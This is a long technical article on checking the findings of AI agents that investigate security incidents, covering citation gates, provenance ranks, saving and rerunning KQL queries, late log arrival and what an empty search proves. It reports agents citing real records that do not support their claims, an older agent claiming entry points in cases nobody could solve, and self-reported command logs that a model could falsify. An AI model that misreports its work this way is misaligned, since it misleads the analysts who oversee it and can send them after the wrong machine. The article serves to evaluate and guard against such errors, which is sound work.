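A strict rule will sometimes reject a true claim. The test data for *witness* come from an intrusion whose real control server was www.venetodns.trade, but the program rejects that finding. The name appears in the computer's memory, but no available record links it to a program that ran. The evidence justifies the rejection, but a SOC that read only the accepted findings would miss the server. The program's report lists each rejected claim and the reason, so an analyst can still follow it up.

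In a larger test, the author ran 1,083 claims through both sets of checks. The program accepted all 519 that the evidence supported and rejected the other 564. The claims concern only two computers, and many repeat one kind of error on different records. The result therefore shows that the comparisons work as designed, but not that the rules would cover a new intrusion.

A rule can rarely settle claims about cause, motive or origin. For claim 6, a program can compare the two session identifiers if the logs contain them. But no log field shows whether the intruder meant to steal the files, so a person has to judge that claim.

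### Claims 2 and 8

Claim 2 of the invented report is false, but it cites a real DHCP entry, which assigns 10.4.7.114 to workstation WS-114. The entry's hash matches, and the address and name are correct, so the claim passes steps 1 and 2.

The lease in that entry began at 03:05 UTC. The agent had asked the DHCP server at 03:20 which machine held the address, and the server returned the current holder. An earlier entry shows that WS-131 held the address from 22:40 the previous evening until 03:01, a period that includes the logon at 02:14:07.

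A rule for identity claims catches the error by comparing three times:

lease start ≤ time of the event < lease end

Without the rule, a reviewer who opened the citation would see a real entry with the right address in it. The "114" in both the address and the workstation's name makes the match look more convincing. A SOC that acted on the claim would disconnect an uninvolved employee's workstation and leave WS-131 on the network. The agent also has to repeat any searches it ran on WS-114 on WS-131.

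Claim 8, the phishing email, has no citation, so it fails at the first line of the checker, though it may still be true. The harness should send it back and let the agent either find the email or change the claim to "origin unknown". The second option has to be available because an agent that must cite something may attach the logon entry from claim 1, which exists and matches its quoted fields but contains nothing about an email.

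### A gate that checks tool calls

Mulder is an open-source agent that investigates disk images, memory copies, network recordings and logs. It won a 2026 contest in which SANS, a security training organization, required entrants to trace every finding to a specific artifact, file, offset or log entry. Each finding Mulder submits must list the identifiers of the tool calls behind it. A server looks up those identifiers in the append-only audit log and rejects the finding if any are missing. The server also blanks out times that appear fabricated.

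The project's documentation describes findings with fabricated citations as structurally impossible to submit. That is true for fabricated identifiers, and checking identifiers is roughly what step 1 of the checker does. Claim 8 would fail this check, but claim 2 would pass because the agent did query the DHCP server.

The project has also published its scores on a NIST practice case about an employee who leaks company data. The project took 20 items from NIST's answer key. A full match means the report stated the exact fact, and detection means it contained at least related evidence. A false positive is a claim that the answer key contradicts. Each model ran three times, and the table gives the medians.

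| Model in Mulder | Full match | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% |

With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent found evidence related to 19 of the 20 items but stated the exact fact for only nine. For the other ten or so, it missed the serial number, filename, time or count. In a SOC, a report that names the right kind of device but the wrong serial number sends someone to the wrong desk.

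The server accepts only findings backed by a real tool call, so every false positive in these reports had a genuine citation. Each one also survived a later phase in which the agent challenges its own conclusions. All three models went through this same check, but two of them had twice the false-positive rate of the third. The errors that get past the check depend largely on how well the model interprets what its tools return.

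Comparing field values would catch some of these errors, such as a miscopied serial number, but not a correct value that the agent had misunderstood, as in claim 2. The Hacker News' *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (2026), by a SANS practitioner, similarly warns that when a tool cites Chrome's own database for browser history, the citation gives the examiner somewhere to start, but someone still has to confirm the claim independently. According to the article, forensic examiners should do this for every source file, while incident responders have more latitude because an organization under attack needs answers quickly. A SOC might therefore run steps 1 and 2 on everything and reserve human judgment for the claims it is about to act on.

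### Ranking evidence by its provenance

Some systems record how far the reviewer can trust the trail behind a finding. Valhuntir's *Architecture*, the documentation for another forensic system, sets out four ranks of provenance:

| Rank | Who recorded the agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | The server that ran the tool | Accepted, highest trust |
| HOOK | The program in which the model runs | Accepted |
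| SHELL | The agent, which lists its own commands | Accepted as self-reported |
| NONE | Nobody | Rejected |

MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. The ranks reflect how much control the model has over the record. A server writes its log regardless of the model's output, but at the SHELL rank the model could list a command it never ran. AIIR's *Security Model*, written when the project had an earlier name, labels this rank "self-reported". A reviewer should rerun those commands before relying on the finding.

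When the agent submits a finding, Valhuntir also checks that each piece of evidence has an identifier that exists in the audit log and a source file on the case's list of registered evidence. The list includes a SHA-256 hash of each file, so an examiner can confirm that the evidence has not changed since the case began.

The system also gives each finding a grounding score, which is advisory and never blocks the finding. A finding scores "strong" if the agent consulted at least two reference sources, such as a collection of detection rules and a database of normal Windows files. The score doesn't measure whether the evidence supports the finding, so an agent could earn a strong score for claim 8 by reading two good references on phishing without having found an email.

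Claim 2 would get the top rank for provenance if a server had logged the DHCP query. Another Valhuntir feature might have prevented the mistake. It adds notes to tool output on what the fields mean and what the evidence can't prove, including the limitation of Amcache. A similar note on DHCP queries could remind the agent that the result shows who holds the address now, and that it should ask who held it at the time of the event.

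Intruders can influence what some logs contain, so an important claim needs support from at least one source that they did not control.

### How often citations support their claims

Much of the research on model citations concerns "deep research" agents, which search the web and write reports with links. Their citations, like citations to log entries, can point to a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3 to 13 percent of the cited web addresses were fabricated.

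According to the paper, studies of the second problem can overstate reliability if they assume every source exists. For example, if 10 percent of citations are invented and 80 percent of the rest support their claims, only 72 percent of all citations are sound.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested both problems together on 14 models, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159 checks, so a checker that stopped at step 1 would have passed nearly all of its citations, yet its sources supported only 48 percent of the claims that cited them.

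Support also fell as the agents searched more. The study varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured the share of cited claims that the sources supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The share of working links hardly changed, so the agents were still finding real pages but describing them less accurately. This matters for investigation agents, which may run dozens of queries on one incident.

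The absolute figures are less certain than the trend. A language model judged whether each page supported the facts, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgments. The study also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so some claims may have been checked against sources the agent didn't intend for them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* quotes an earlier benchmark that put citation accuracy at 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent and 94 percent for Claude with web search. Log entries are shorter than web pages and have named fields, so an agent may misquote them less often, but 43 failed logons look almost identical, which makes it easy to cite the wrong one.

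In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where such errors enter a report. They studied three systems in which several agents pass notes to one another before an "orchestrator" agent writes the final text. An automated judge compared each agent's sentences with what that agent had received and sorted the mistakes into four types: a claim with no basis in the input, a claim based on a note that had no citation, a claim that lost its citation, and a claim with only some of the citations it needed. The last type would apply to claim 6 if the agent cited the logon but not the archive. On a sample of 50 sentences, the judge agreed with human reviewers 76 percent of the time.

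Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 1 to 15 percent of their sentences. In a system called AI-Q, an agent that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62 percent of its sentences. The orchestrator introduced 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About a third of those were claims that its input didn't support, and the rest were faulty or missing citations for claims that the input did support.

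Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and gave it raw extracts from the sources instead of other agents' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5 percent, with no loss in report quality. The improvement is modest, but an investigation agent can adopt both changes easily. Its harness can attach the identifier to each log entry as the agent reads it, and pass the entries to the step that writes the report. In the design by Eilertsen and colleagues, the final model call would then receive the original values instead of only a summary.

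## Saving and rerunning the agent's queries

To check claim 3 (43 failed logons), a reviewer has to rerun the agent's query and compare the results. This is possible only if the harness saved enough detail about the first run. The numbers may still differ for reasons unrelated to the agent, so the reviewer also needs a way to find out why.

### What to save with each query

Suppose the organization uses Microsoft Sentinel, a SIEM whose query language is KQL (Kusto Query Language). The agent ran this query for claim 3:

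```
SecurityEvent
| where TimeGenerated between (datetime(2026-11-10T02:04:07Z) .. datetime(2026-11-10T02:14:07Z))
| where Computer == "FS-02"
| where EventID == 4625
| count
```

The first line names a table of Windows security events. Each later line takes the rows from the line above and filters or counts them. The number 4625 is the Windows code for a failed logon. To repeat the query and interpret the result, a reviewer needs ten items:

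| Item | Value for claim 3 | Reason to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The query above | "Searched for failed logons" could describe many queries |
| Data source | Workspace soc-prod, table SecurityEvent | Several workspaces may have a table with this name |
| Start and end | 10 November 2026, 02:04:07 to 02:14:07 | "The last hour" depends on when someone runs the query |
| Time zone | UTC | The same digits in another zone select other records |
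| Execution time | 03:18:42 UTC | Separates records the agent could have seen from later arrivals |
| Permissions | Account soc-agent, may read all server logs | A user with fewer rights may get fewer rows and no warning |
| Row limit | None | A limit can cut off the result |
| Sort order | Event time, then record identifier | Determines which rows fall within a limit, and keeps the hash stable |
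| Row count | 43 | Quickest comparison |
| Hash of the results | c41e09d7… | Reveals a changed row when the count stays the same |

The last line of the query reduces the rows to a single count, 43, and hashing that number adds no information. The harness should also fetch the matching rows, sort them, convert their timestamps to UTC and hash the result. Sorting is needed because a database can return the same rows in a different order on each run, which could change the hash.

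The SIEM can supply part of this record. Once a SOC switches on the logging, Microsoft creates an audit record when a query runs, and the SOC can copy those records to separate storage. According to Microsoft, each one includes the full query text, the start and end of the requested time range in UTC, and a "thumbprint", which is a hash of the query's structure. The thumbprint helps an analyst find similar queries but can't reveal a change in the results, so the harness still has to hash the rows. Microsoft's *LAQueryLogs*, the reference page for these records, also lists fields that identify the caller. Microsoft has warned that the logging leaves out some queries, including those from scheduled detection rules and the hunting page. A SOC can run a test query through the agent's connection to see whether it is logged.

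Tsegai and colleagues saved the queries, arguments and results of 6,235 test investigations. Two programs that shared no code then used the transcripts to determine whether each investigation had retrieved any records, and they gave the same answer in every case. Because the transcripts were complete, the researchers could check this part of their analysis without running an agent again.

### Why the same query returns a different result

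When a rerun query returns different results, a relative time range is the easiest cause to prevent. A filter such as `TimeGenerated > ago(1h)` covers 02:18 to 03:18 when the agent runs it at 03:18, but 08:00 to 09:00 when a reviewer runs it at 09:00. The harness should convert relative times to absolute ones before sending the query. The benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues anchors each search to the alert's timestamp.

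Some records arrive after the agent has searched. Microsoft puts the average delay within its log service at under 10 seconds, but its activity logs, which record changes to cloud resources, take 3 to 20 minutes. A relative time range makes late records easier to miss. Microsoft gives the example of a rule that looks back over the previous five minutes and an event that arrives two minutes late. The first run happens before the event arrives. By the second run, the event is in the SIEM but is more than five minutes old, so neither run reports it.

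Longer delays can change an event's recorded time. Microsoft's service keeps the original time if it is no more than two days before the service receives the record, and otherwise replaces it with the time of receipt. If a laptop reconnects after three days offline, its oldest events will appear under the wrong date, so rerunning the query over the original period won't find them.

Logs also expire. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong results of an investigation agent at a large internet company and found that expired logs caused 61.8 percent of them. Most of the attacks they analyzed lasted less than four hours, but a few lasted up to a month, and by then the earliest evidence may be gone.

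A query with a row limit may return different rows when rerun. In KQL, for example, `take 100` returns any 100 matching rows. Sorting the rows before applying the limit fixes this, provided the sort leaves no ties. The harness may also impose its own limit. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for investigation agents, returns at most 15 rows per query, while *CT0* (2026) allows 50 rows or 18,000 characters. Under the 15-row limit, an agent that listed the failed logons instead of counting them would see only 15 of the 43.

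A count can change between runs if the query uses sampling or estimation. KQL's `sample` operator picks rows at random, and its `dcount` function estimates the number of distinct values. An agent can use `dcount` to estimate how many accounts an intruder tried, but it needs an exact count to claim an exact number.

A field's name or format may also have changed since the first run. A renamed field usually produces an error, but a changed format is harder to notice. If a new parser writes the server's name as "fs-02.example.com", the filter `Computer == "FS-02"` still runs but matches nothing. The harness can make such changes visible by saving the list of fields and one sample row with each query.

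Whether the row count rose or fell helps narrow down the cause. Records that arrive late add rows, and log expiry removes the oldest ones. A parser change often removes every row from one source after a certain date. If the count is the same but the hash is different, the reviewer should compare individual rows.

### Exporting the matching rows

If the logs will expire before the case closes, the harness should export the matching rows when the agent runs the query. The export should include the saved query record, the hash and the raw text of each entry, because a parser may have dropped or misread a field. The SOC should store the export where the agent can't change it.

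If the harness exports only the matching rows, a reviewer can confirm that the agent counted 43 rows correctly, but can't see what a better query would have found. If the agent filtered on the wrong field, the records it missed will expire with the rest of the log. For important claims, the harness should export a wider set, such as every logon event on FS-02 from midnight to 04:00, including successful logons. At roughly one kilobyte per row, 10,000 events take up about 10 megabytes.

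### Claim 3: 43 failed logons or 61

At 09:00, a reviewer runs the saved query for claim 3 and gets 61, which differs from the agent's result. The query text, time range and permissions are the same, so some records most likely arrived late.

Sentinel keeps two times for each record. `TimeGenerated` is normally the time of the event, and the function `ingestion_time()` returns the time when the record became available for queries. LogScale, another log system, makes a similar distinction between event and ingest timestamps, as LogScale's *FAQ* explains. The reviewer can use the second time to split the 61 records into those that arrived before the agent's query and those that arrived after it:

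```
SecurityEvent
| where TimeGenerated between (datetime(2026-11-10T02:04:07Z) .. datetime(2026-11-10T02:14:07Z))
| where Computer == "FS-02"
| where EventID == 4625
| extend Arrived = ingestion_time()
| summarize Failures = count(),
            FirstEvent = min(TimeGenerated), LastEvent = max(TimeGenerated),
            FirstArrival = min(Arrived), LastArrival = max(Arrived)
  by Late = (Arrived > datetime(2026-11-10T03:18:42Z))
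```

The result has two rows:

| Late | Failures | First event | Last event | First arrival | Last arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | 43 | 02:04:31 | 02:13:58 | 02:05:02 | 02:14:40 |
| true | 18 | 02:08:06 | 02:10:21 | 03:41:15 | 03:41:16 |

The 18 late records cover a little over two minutes of activity and arrived within a second of each other, 22 minutes after the agent's query. This suggests that FS-02 failed to upload one batch and sent it again later. If the first row had shown 40 instead of 43, late arrival would not have explained the whole difference, and the reviewer would have had to look for another cause, such as duplicates or a changed record.

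The reviewer can also reproduce the agent's number by adding one line before `count`:

```
| where ingestion_time() <= datetime(2026-11-10T03:18:42Z)
```

This version returns 43, which shows that the agent accurately reported what the SIEM held at the time. The version without the line returns 61, which is the better count of failed logons. Claim 3 is therefore wrong, but the agent did not invent or misread anything. The corrected claim should read "61 failed logons on FS-02 between 02:04:07 and 02:14:07 UTC, according to records available at 09:00".

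Microsoft describes ingestion times as approximate and warns against using them to order ingestion operations. They are also empty if the table's ingestion-time policy was off when the data arrived. A gap of 22 minutes leaves little doubt that the late records arrived after the agent's query, but if they had arrived within seconds of it, the reviewer would have had to compare them with the saved rows one by one.

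The reviewer should then check whether the 18 records affect anything else in the report. Sixty-one failures in ten minutes suggest password guessing about as strongly as 43 do. But if some of the 18 came from an address that does not appear in the first 43, the SOC has another machine to investigate.

Waiting longer before the first search would prevent some of these differences. Microsoft builds a five-minute delay into its scheduled detection rules for this reason. A SOC can measure the usual delay for each log source, such as the time by which 99 percent of records arrive, and have the harness repeat important queries after that delay. Microsoft notes that each table in a combined query has its own delay, so the harness has to wait for the slowest. Even that wait would not have caught the failed upload from FS-02, so the SOC needs to rerun the query behind any important count before closing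 the case.

### Running the agent again

Rerunning the agent is a different test from rerunning its query. A saved query is fixed text, but a model's output is usually partly random, so the agent may search different tables the second time. A second investigation that also produces 43 may have repeated the same mistake, and one that produces a different number leaves the reviewer with two investigations to check.

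Li and colleagues measured this variation by having each agent investigate every test case three times. The company's older agent, which wrote its own queries, gave the same result all three times in 66.5 percent of cases, including some in which it failed every time. The newer agent, SherAgent, did so in 88.5 percent.

In another test, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each question in their benchmark. The average score rose from about 0.29 for one attempt to 0.62 for the best of ten. The model could often find an answer it had missed on an earlier attempt, but the researchers needed an answer key, which a SOC doesn't have, to know which attempt was best.

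A majority vote doesn't solve this problem. Tsegai and colleagues tested a design that investigated each alert three times and took the most common verdict. It dismissed 54.2 percent of the alerts that belonged to an attack. A simpler design that investigated each alert once dismissed 40.4 percent and used less than a fifth as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Running the agent again can show that a conclusion is unstable, but a conclusion that stays the same still needs to be checked against the logs.

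### Queries that reproduce but don't support the claim

The corrected query for claim 3 returns 61 every time once all the records have arrived. A query with the wrong field, a bad join or too narrow a filter can also return the same wrong result every time.

Windows events contain several fields that look interchangeable. `Computer` is the machine that recorded the failed logon, while `WorkstationName` is the machine the attempt came from. If the agent filters on `WorkstationName == "FS-02"`, it counts attempts from the file server instead of attempts to log on to it. The count may look plausible, and rerunning the query will reproduce it without revealing the mistake.

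Even specialists can mix up such fields. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) introduces its subject with the question of which devices connected to a certain address in the last week. The query printed as the answer filters on `LocalIP`, the device's own address, and considers only each device's latest connection. It finds devices that last connected from the address, as the caption correctly states, rather than devices that connected to it.

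A join can return the wrong rows without an error message. Suppose all 61 failures came from 10.4.7.114, and the agent adds the workstation's name from a table of DHCP leases, which has one lease of that address for WS-131 and another for WS-114. KQL's default join keeps only one failure per address before matching, so it returns two rows. An inner join pairs every failure with both leases and returns 122 rows, half of them naming the wrong workstation. The inner join returns the correct 61 rows, all naming WS-131, only if the query also checks that each failure falls between the start and end of the lease.

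A filter can also be accurate but too narrow for the claim. Event 4625 on FS-02 records failed attempts to log on to FS-02 itself. If the intruder tested passwords directly against the server that checks them, that server would log the failures, usually under a different event code. The ten-minute range would also miss a slow attack that began at midnight.

To find these errors, a reviewer can describe the query in plain words and compare the description with the claim. For example, "failed logons recorded by FS-02 in these ten minutes" is narrower than "failed logons". The reviewer can also remove one filter at a time. If the count rises from 61 to several hundred without the filter on FS-02, someone may have been trying passwords on other servers, or a misconfigured program may be failing to log on everywhere. Either would change how the SOC interprets the original 61 failures.

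### How accurately models write security queries

ExCyTIn-Bench tests whether an agent can find answers by querying logs. Wu and colleagues simulated eight attacks in a fictional company's Microsoft cloud environment and collected 57 log tables. They linked alerts to the accounts, addresses and files in them. For each question, they picked two alerts, described the first and asked about something connected with the second. The test set has 589 questions. The agent must work out the tables' structure itself and can take up to 25 steps.

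A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer earns partial credit if it contains a result from an earlier step, with 0.4 for the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average in the 2026 version, at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. GPT-4o scored 0.293. These averages include partial credit, so the best model answered at most about 61 percent of the questions correctly. Both leading models date from November 2025, so current models probably score higher.

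The grading gives an agent full credit if it names two accounts and only one is correct. Wu and colleagues consulted security experts, who considered a shortlist of two helpful. A SOC can use the shortlist as a lead, but a report that names both accounts as compromised contains a false claim.

An agent can give a correct answer that its queries don't support. In one example, GPT-4o had to identify the account behind a suspicious inbox rule, a setting that automatically moves or deletes email. It took the account's identifier from a query that returned evidence for a different alert, about a click on a malicious link. The answer was correct because both alerts involved the same account. Citing that query in an investigation report would have provided no evidence about the inbox rule.

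Across the models, the share of queries that ran and returned rows correlated closely with the score (0.86). Models that write better queries are probably better at other parts of the task too, so better queries may not explain all of the difference. The choice of tables also affected the score. In a shorter test, GPT-4o scored 0.459 with alerts alone, 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with raw logs alone. Its queries are therefore likely to be least reliable where an intruder has triggered no alerts.

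The benchmark has changed since then. *CT0*, from October 2026, counts 599 questions in the current public test set. It uses 84 of them, allows only six queries per question and requires an exact answer. Its scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

Muzammil and colleagues tested the queries themselves. They gave nine models 230 requests in plain English and compared each model's KQL with a query written by a person. Some scores measure whether a query is valid, and others how closely it matches the reference. The score for filter columns, for example, is

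shared columns ÷ all columns that appear in either query.

If the reference filters on time, threat type and email policy, and the model leaves out the policy, the score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The table gives the averages for three setups:

| Setup | Valid syntax | Columns exist | Correct tables | Filter columns | Filter values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, request only | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.404 | 0.520 |
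| GPT-5 with table descriptions and examples | 0.930 | 0.861 | 0.283 | 0.114 | 0.377 |
| Small model's draft, corrected by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.987 | 0.906 | 0.659 | 0.537 | 0.562 |

In all three setups, the models wrote valid queries far more often than they chose the same filters as the reference. The low filter scores overstate the errors, because an extra condition lowers the score even if it is correct. This may partly explain why GPT-5 matched the reference less well when it had more information. The study compared the text of the queries without running them on logs, so it can't show how many would have returned the wrong records.

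Before running any query, the harness should use a parser to check its syntax and column names. Prompt instructions are a poor substitute. When Muzammil and colleagues added rules to the prompt telling a small model to use only the columns supplied, it referred to undefined columns more often. A parser will still accept a query that filters on a real but unsuitable column, and the researchers warn that such a query can silently return no rows and leave a threat undetected.

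### Query templates

A SOC can avoid some of these errors by having people write the queries in advance. In a template for failed logons, the table, event code and join are fixed, and the agent fills in only the server, start time and end time. Once an analyst has reviewed the template, anyone reviewing a report has to check only those three values.

Li and colleagues gave SherAgent query templates for different kinds of activity, each of which limits the search and leaves out fields that an investigator rarely needs. If a query finds nothing useful, the agent widens it in set steps. In one case, it was looking for the origin of a malicious script disguised as a text file. Searching for the file's name without its extension did not help, so the agent searched for the folder's name. That search led to the archive that had contained the file and the program that had downloaded it. The older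 agent had retrieved every field and overlooked the one that showed someone renaming the file.

The researchers compared the two agents, both running the same model, on 175 cases that analysts could solve. SherAgent found the correct entry point in 92.2 percent of runs, and the older agent did so in 61.1 percent. Most of these cases had missing logs, a problem SherAgent was designed to handle. The gap was smaller on the 50 randomly chosen cases with complete logs, where SherAgent was correct in about 99 percent of runs and the older agent in about 77 percent.

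The researchers also tested both agents on 25 cases that nobody could solve from the available logs. The older agent claimed to have found the entry point in 17 to 22 of them, depending on the run, while SherAgent did so in two or three. The researchers had picked these cases because the older agent had already made such claims about them, so the comparison favors SherAgent. SherAgent also had better ways to filter results and track its progress, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the templates.

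Templates can't make up for a poor choice of search. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents that could use only four prepared search operations and a list of machines, yet each of the five designs dismissed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts. Templates also cover only the situations that their writers expected. In the study by Li and colleagues, gaps in the set steps for widening a search caused only 0.8 percent of the wrong results, but a SOC that faces less familiar attacks may run into such gaps more often.

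A SOC can combine templates with free-form queries, as Eilertsen and colleagues did, and have the harness mark each free-form query in the report so that reviewers know which ones to read in full. The saved record should include the template's name and version as well as the final query text, because someone may correct the template before the reviewer reruns the query.

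## Checking a finding that nothing happened

Claim 7 states that the intruder touched no other server. No log entry can show this, because systems record the events that occur, not the ones that don't. The best the agent can cite is a search that found nothing:

```
SecurityEvent
| where TimeGenerated between (datetime(2026-11-10T02:14:07Z) .. datetime(2026-11-10T03:19:00Z))
| where Computer != "FS-02"
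| where EventID == 4624
| where IpAddress == "10.4.7.114"
```

Windows event 4624 records a successful logon. The query searched for these events from the intruder's address on every server except FS-02 and matched no rows. The result would be empty if no such logon took place, but also if a server had stopped sending logs or the intruder had used another address.

*Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* warns that a failed query can also look like one that found nothing. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends labeling the outcome of every lookup as a value, an empty match, an error, or stale data. If a required lookup returns no value, the agent should name what is missing and either withhold its conclusion or pass the case to a person. An empty match counts as a "no" only if the people who wrote the agent's rules have decided that the source covers enough.

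Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, define "enough". Let *S(q)* be everything the question covers and *S(E)* everything the evidence covers. Finding nothing justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for *S(E)* and

*S(q)* ⊆ *S(E)*.

For claim 7, *S(q)* includes every other server, every account and address the intruder could have used, and the whole period of the intrusion, but the agent's query covers only one address for 65 minutes. Four checks show how far the two differ.

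### Was the source reporting throughout?

Suppose the organization has five Windows servers: FS-01, FS-02, FS-03, an application server called APP-01, and DC-01, which checks passwords. The reviewer counts the entries from the other four in 20-minute steps:

```
SecurityEvent
| where Computer in ("FS-01", "FS-03", "APP-01", "DC-01")
| make-series Entries = count() default = 0
    on TimeGenerated from datetime(2026-11-10T01:20:00Z)
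    to datetime(2026-11-10T03:20:00Z) step 20m
    by Computer
```

| Server | 01:20 | 01:40 | 02:00 | 02:20 | 02:40 | 03:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-01 | 212 | 205 | 219 | 208 | 214 | 210 |
| FS-03 | 188 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| APP-01 | 347 | 351 | 339 | 360 | 344 | 352 |
| DC-01 | 1,904 | 1,877 | 1,962 | 1,931 | 1,890 | 1,915 |

FS-03 stopped sending logs at 01:50, 24 minutes before the logon to FS-02, so the agent's query could not have found a later logon on FS-03. The reviewer ran the count at 09:00 and still got zeros, so a short delay like the one that affected claim 3 doesn't explain the gap.

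Counting entries in short intervals also reveals a server that stops sending entries and then resumes, which checking only the time of its latest entry would miss. A server that sent nothing during the two hours would have no row in the result, so the reviewer has to compare the result with the organization's list of servers. Some servers are also quiet at night, so the reviewer has to compare a low count with the same hours on earlier nights.

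A SOC can automate this check. Google Cloud's *Monitor ingestion data* describes an alert that fires when logs stop for a set time, such as 60 minutes. That setting would have produced an alert about FS-03 at 02:50, before the agent searched. But if several servers share a collector, the collector's total stays above zero when one server stops sending logs, so the SOC needs a separate count for each server. A daily dashboard is too slow for this. The one in Google Cloud's *Silent-host monitoring* can be up to six hours behind and doesn't support alerts.

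The gap may have an innocent cause, such as a full disk. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* points out that some intruders change or delete a machine's logs to avoid detection, so an unexplained gap in logging just before a suspicious logon is worth investigating in its own right.

### Does the source record this kind of event?

A server can send thousands of log entries without recording logons, so the reviewer next counts the entries with event ID 4624 (successful logon) from each server. FS-01, APP-01 and DC-01 all have some.

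Human investigators at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, had trouble with this check in 2023, when an intruder was downloading files from Okta's customer support system. Bradbury (2023) explains in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that opening a file from a support case created one type of log event, while opening it from the Files tab created a different one. The intruder used the Files tab, but the investigators concentrated on the logs linked to support cases and did not identify the suspicious downloads for 14 days.

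They found the missing events after a customer, BeyondTrust, gave them an address the intruder had used. Searching by address didn't require knowing the right event type. Two days later, they noticed that the logs for the intruder's final hours were missing. Rerunning a query filled the gap and led them to more downloaded files.

### Does the same query find a known event?

A reviewer can test a query by checking whether it finds an event known to have happened. For claim 7, if the reviewer deletes the line that excludes FS-02, the query should return the 02:14:07 logon from claim 1. If it doesn't, the table, event code, address field or time range is wrong, and the empty result doesn't support claim 7.

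This test covers only FS-02's entries. Another server's logs may store the address in a different format, so each server needs its own known event. The SOC can create these events by logging on to every server from a test machine once an hour. A search for the test machine's address should then find a logon on each server. On this night, it would have found none on FS-03 after 01:50. At Okta, a test download from the Files tab would have shown that the searches missed that kind of access.

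### Did the query cover the right hosts, names and times?

The agent's query passes the third check on FS-01, APP-01 and DC-01, but it is still too narrow. An intruder who moved on from FS-02 would normally appear on the next server under FS-02's address, not 10.4.7.114. The search also starts at 02:14:07, but WS-131 had held 10.4.7.114 since 22:40 the previous evening, and the intruder may have used WS-131 to reach another server earlier.

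The reviewer therefore searches the period from 22:40 to 09:00 for logons from either address, and for logons by the service account from anywhere. The first check must also cover this longer period. The wider search finds nothing on FS-01 or APP-01. On DC-01, it finds only logons by FS-02's own computer account, which also appear on all the other nights.

Expired logs also limit what an empty search can show. If a server keeps 90 days of logs, an empty search can't support a claim that nothing happened in the past year. It can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, so the relevant logs may have expired before anyone searches them.

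For FS-03, the reviewer needs another source. The server's log may still be on its disk if nobody has deleted it. DC-01's log may also help, because an account often requests a ticket from DC-01 before connecting to a file server. A ticket request for FS-03 from the intruder's address would be strong evidence against claim 7. Finding no such request would not prove the claim, because some ways of logging on don't use these tickets.

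Until someone examines FS-03, the corrected claim should read: "Between 22:40 and 09:00 UTC, the SIEM shows no logon to FS-01 or APP-01 from 10.4.7.114, from FS-02 or by the service account, and only routine logons to DC-01. FS-03 sent no logs after 01:50, so it is unknown whether the intruder reached it."

### How much an empty result proves

The value of an empty result depends on how likely the search was to find something if there was something to find. In terms of odds:

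odds after the search = odds before × *P*(empty if the intruder was there) ÷ *P*(empty if not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the intruder wasn't there, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

Suppose the reviewer starts with a 20 percent chance that the intruder reached any given server, or odds of 0.25. On FS-01, the search would find 95 percent of such visits, so it would come back empty 5 percent of the time if the intruder was there and every time if not. The ratio of those two rates is 0.05, so an empty result lowers the odds to 0.0125, a chance of about 1.2 percent. On FS-03, the search after 01:50 comes back empty whether or not the intruder was there, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20 percent.

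Claim 7 covers all the servers together, so it can't be more certain than the finding for the least certain server. If we treat the servers as independent, the claim has at least a 20 percent chance of being false, however thoroughly the agent searches the other servers.

### What agents do with empty results

Tsegai and colleagues measured how agents respond to empty results. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity from a test network through a working SIEM. The recording includes a staged attack with known events, so the researchers could label each alert. Each agent had to dismiss or escalate 1,247 alerts one at a time, and 225 of them were attack-related.

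The study compared five ways of organizing an agent, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and then decides. ReAct uses each result to choose the next search, up to five times. Self-Consistency is the majority-vote design, while Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification have the model review its own decision. Direct-Prompt missed the fewest attacks, but it still dismissed 40.4 percent of the attack-related alerts. The worst approach dismissed 70.2 percent.

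Dismissals were far more common when none of an agent's searches had returned a record:

| Approach | Attacks dismissed, no records returned | Attacks dismissed, some records returned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |

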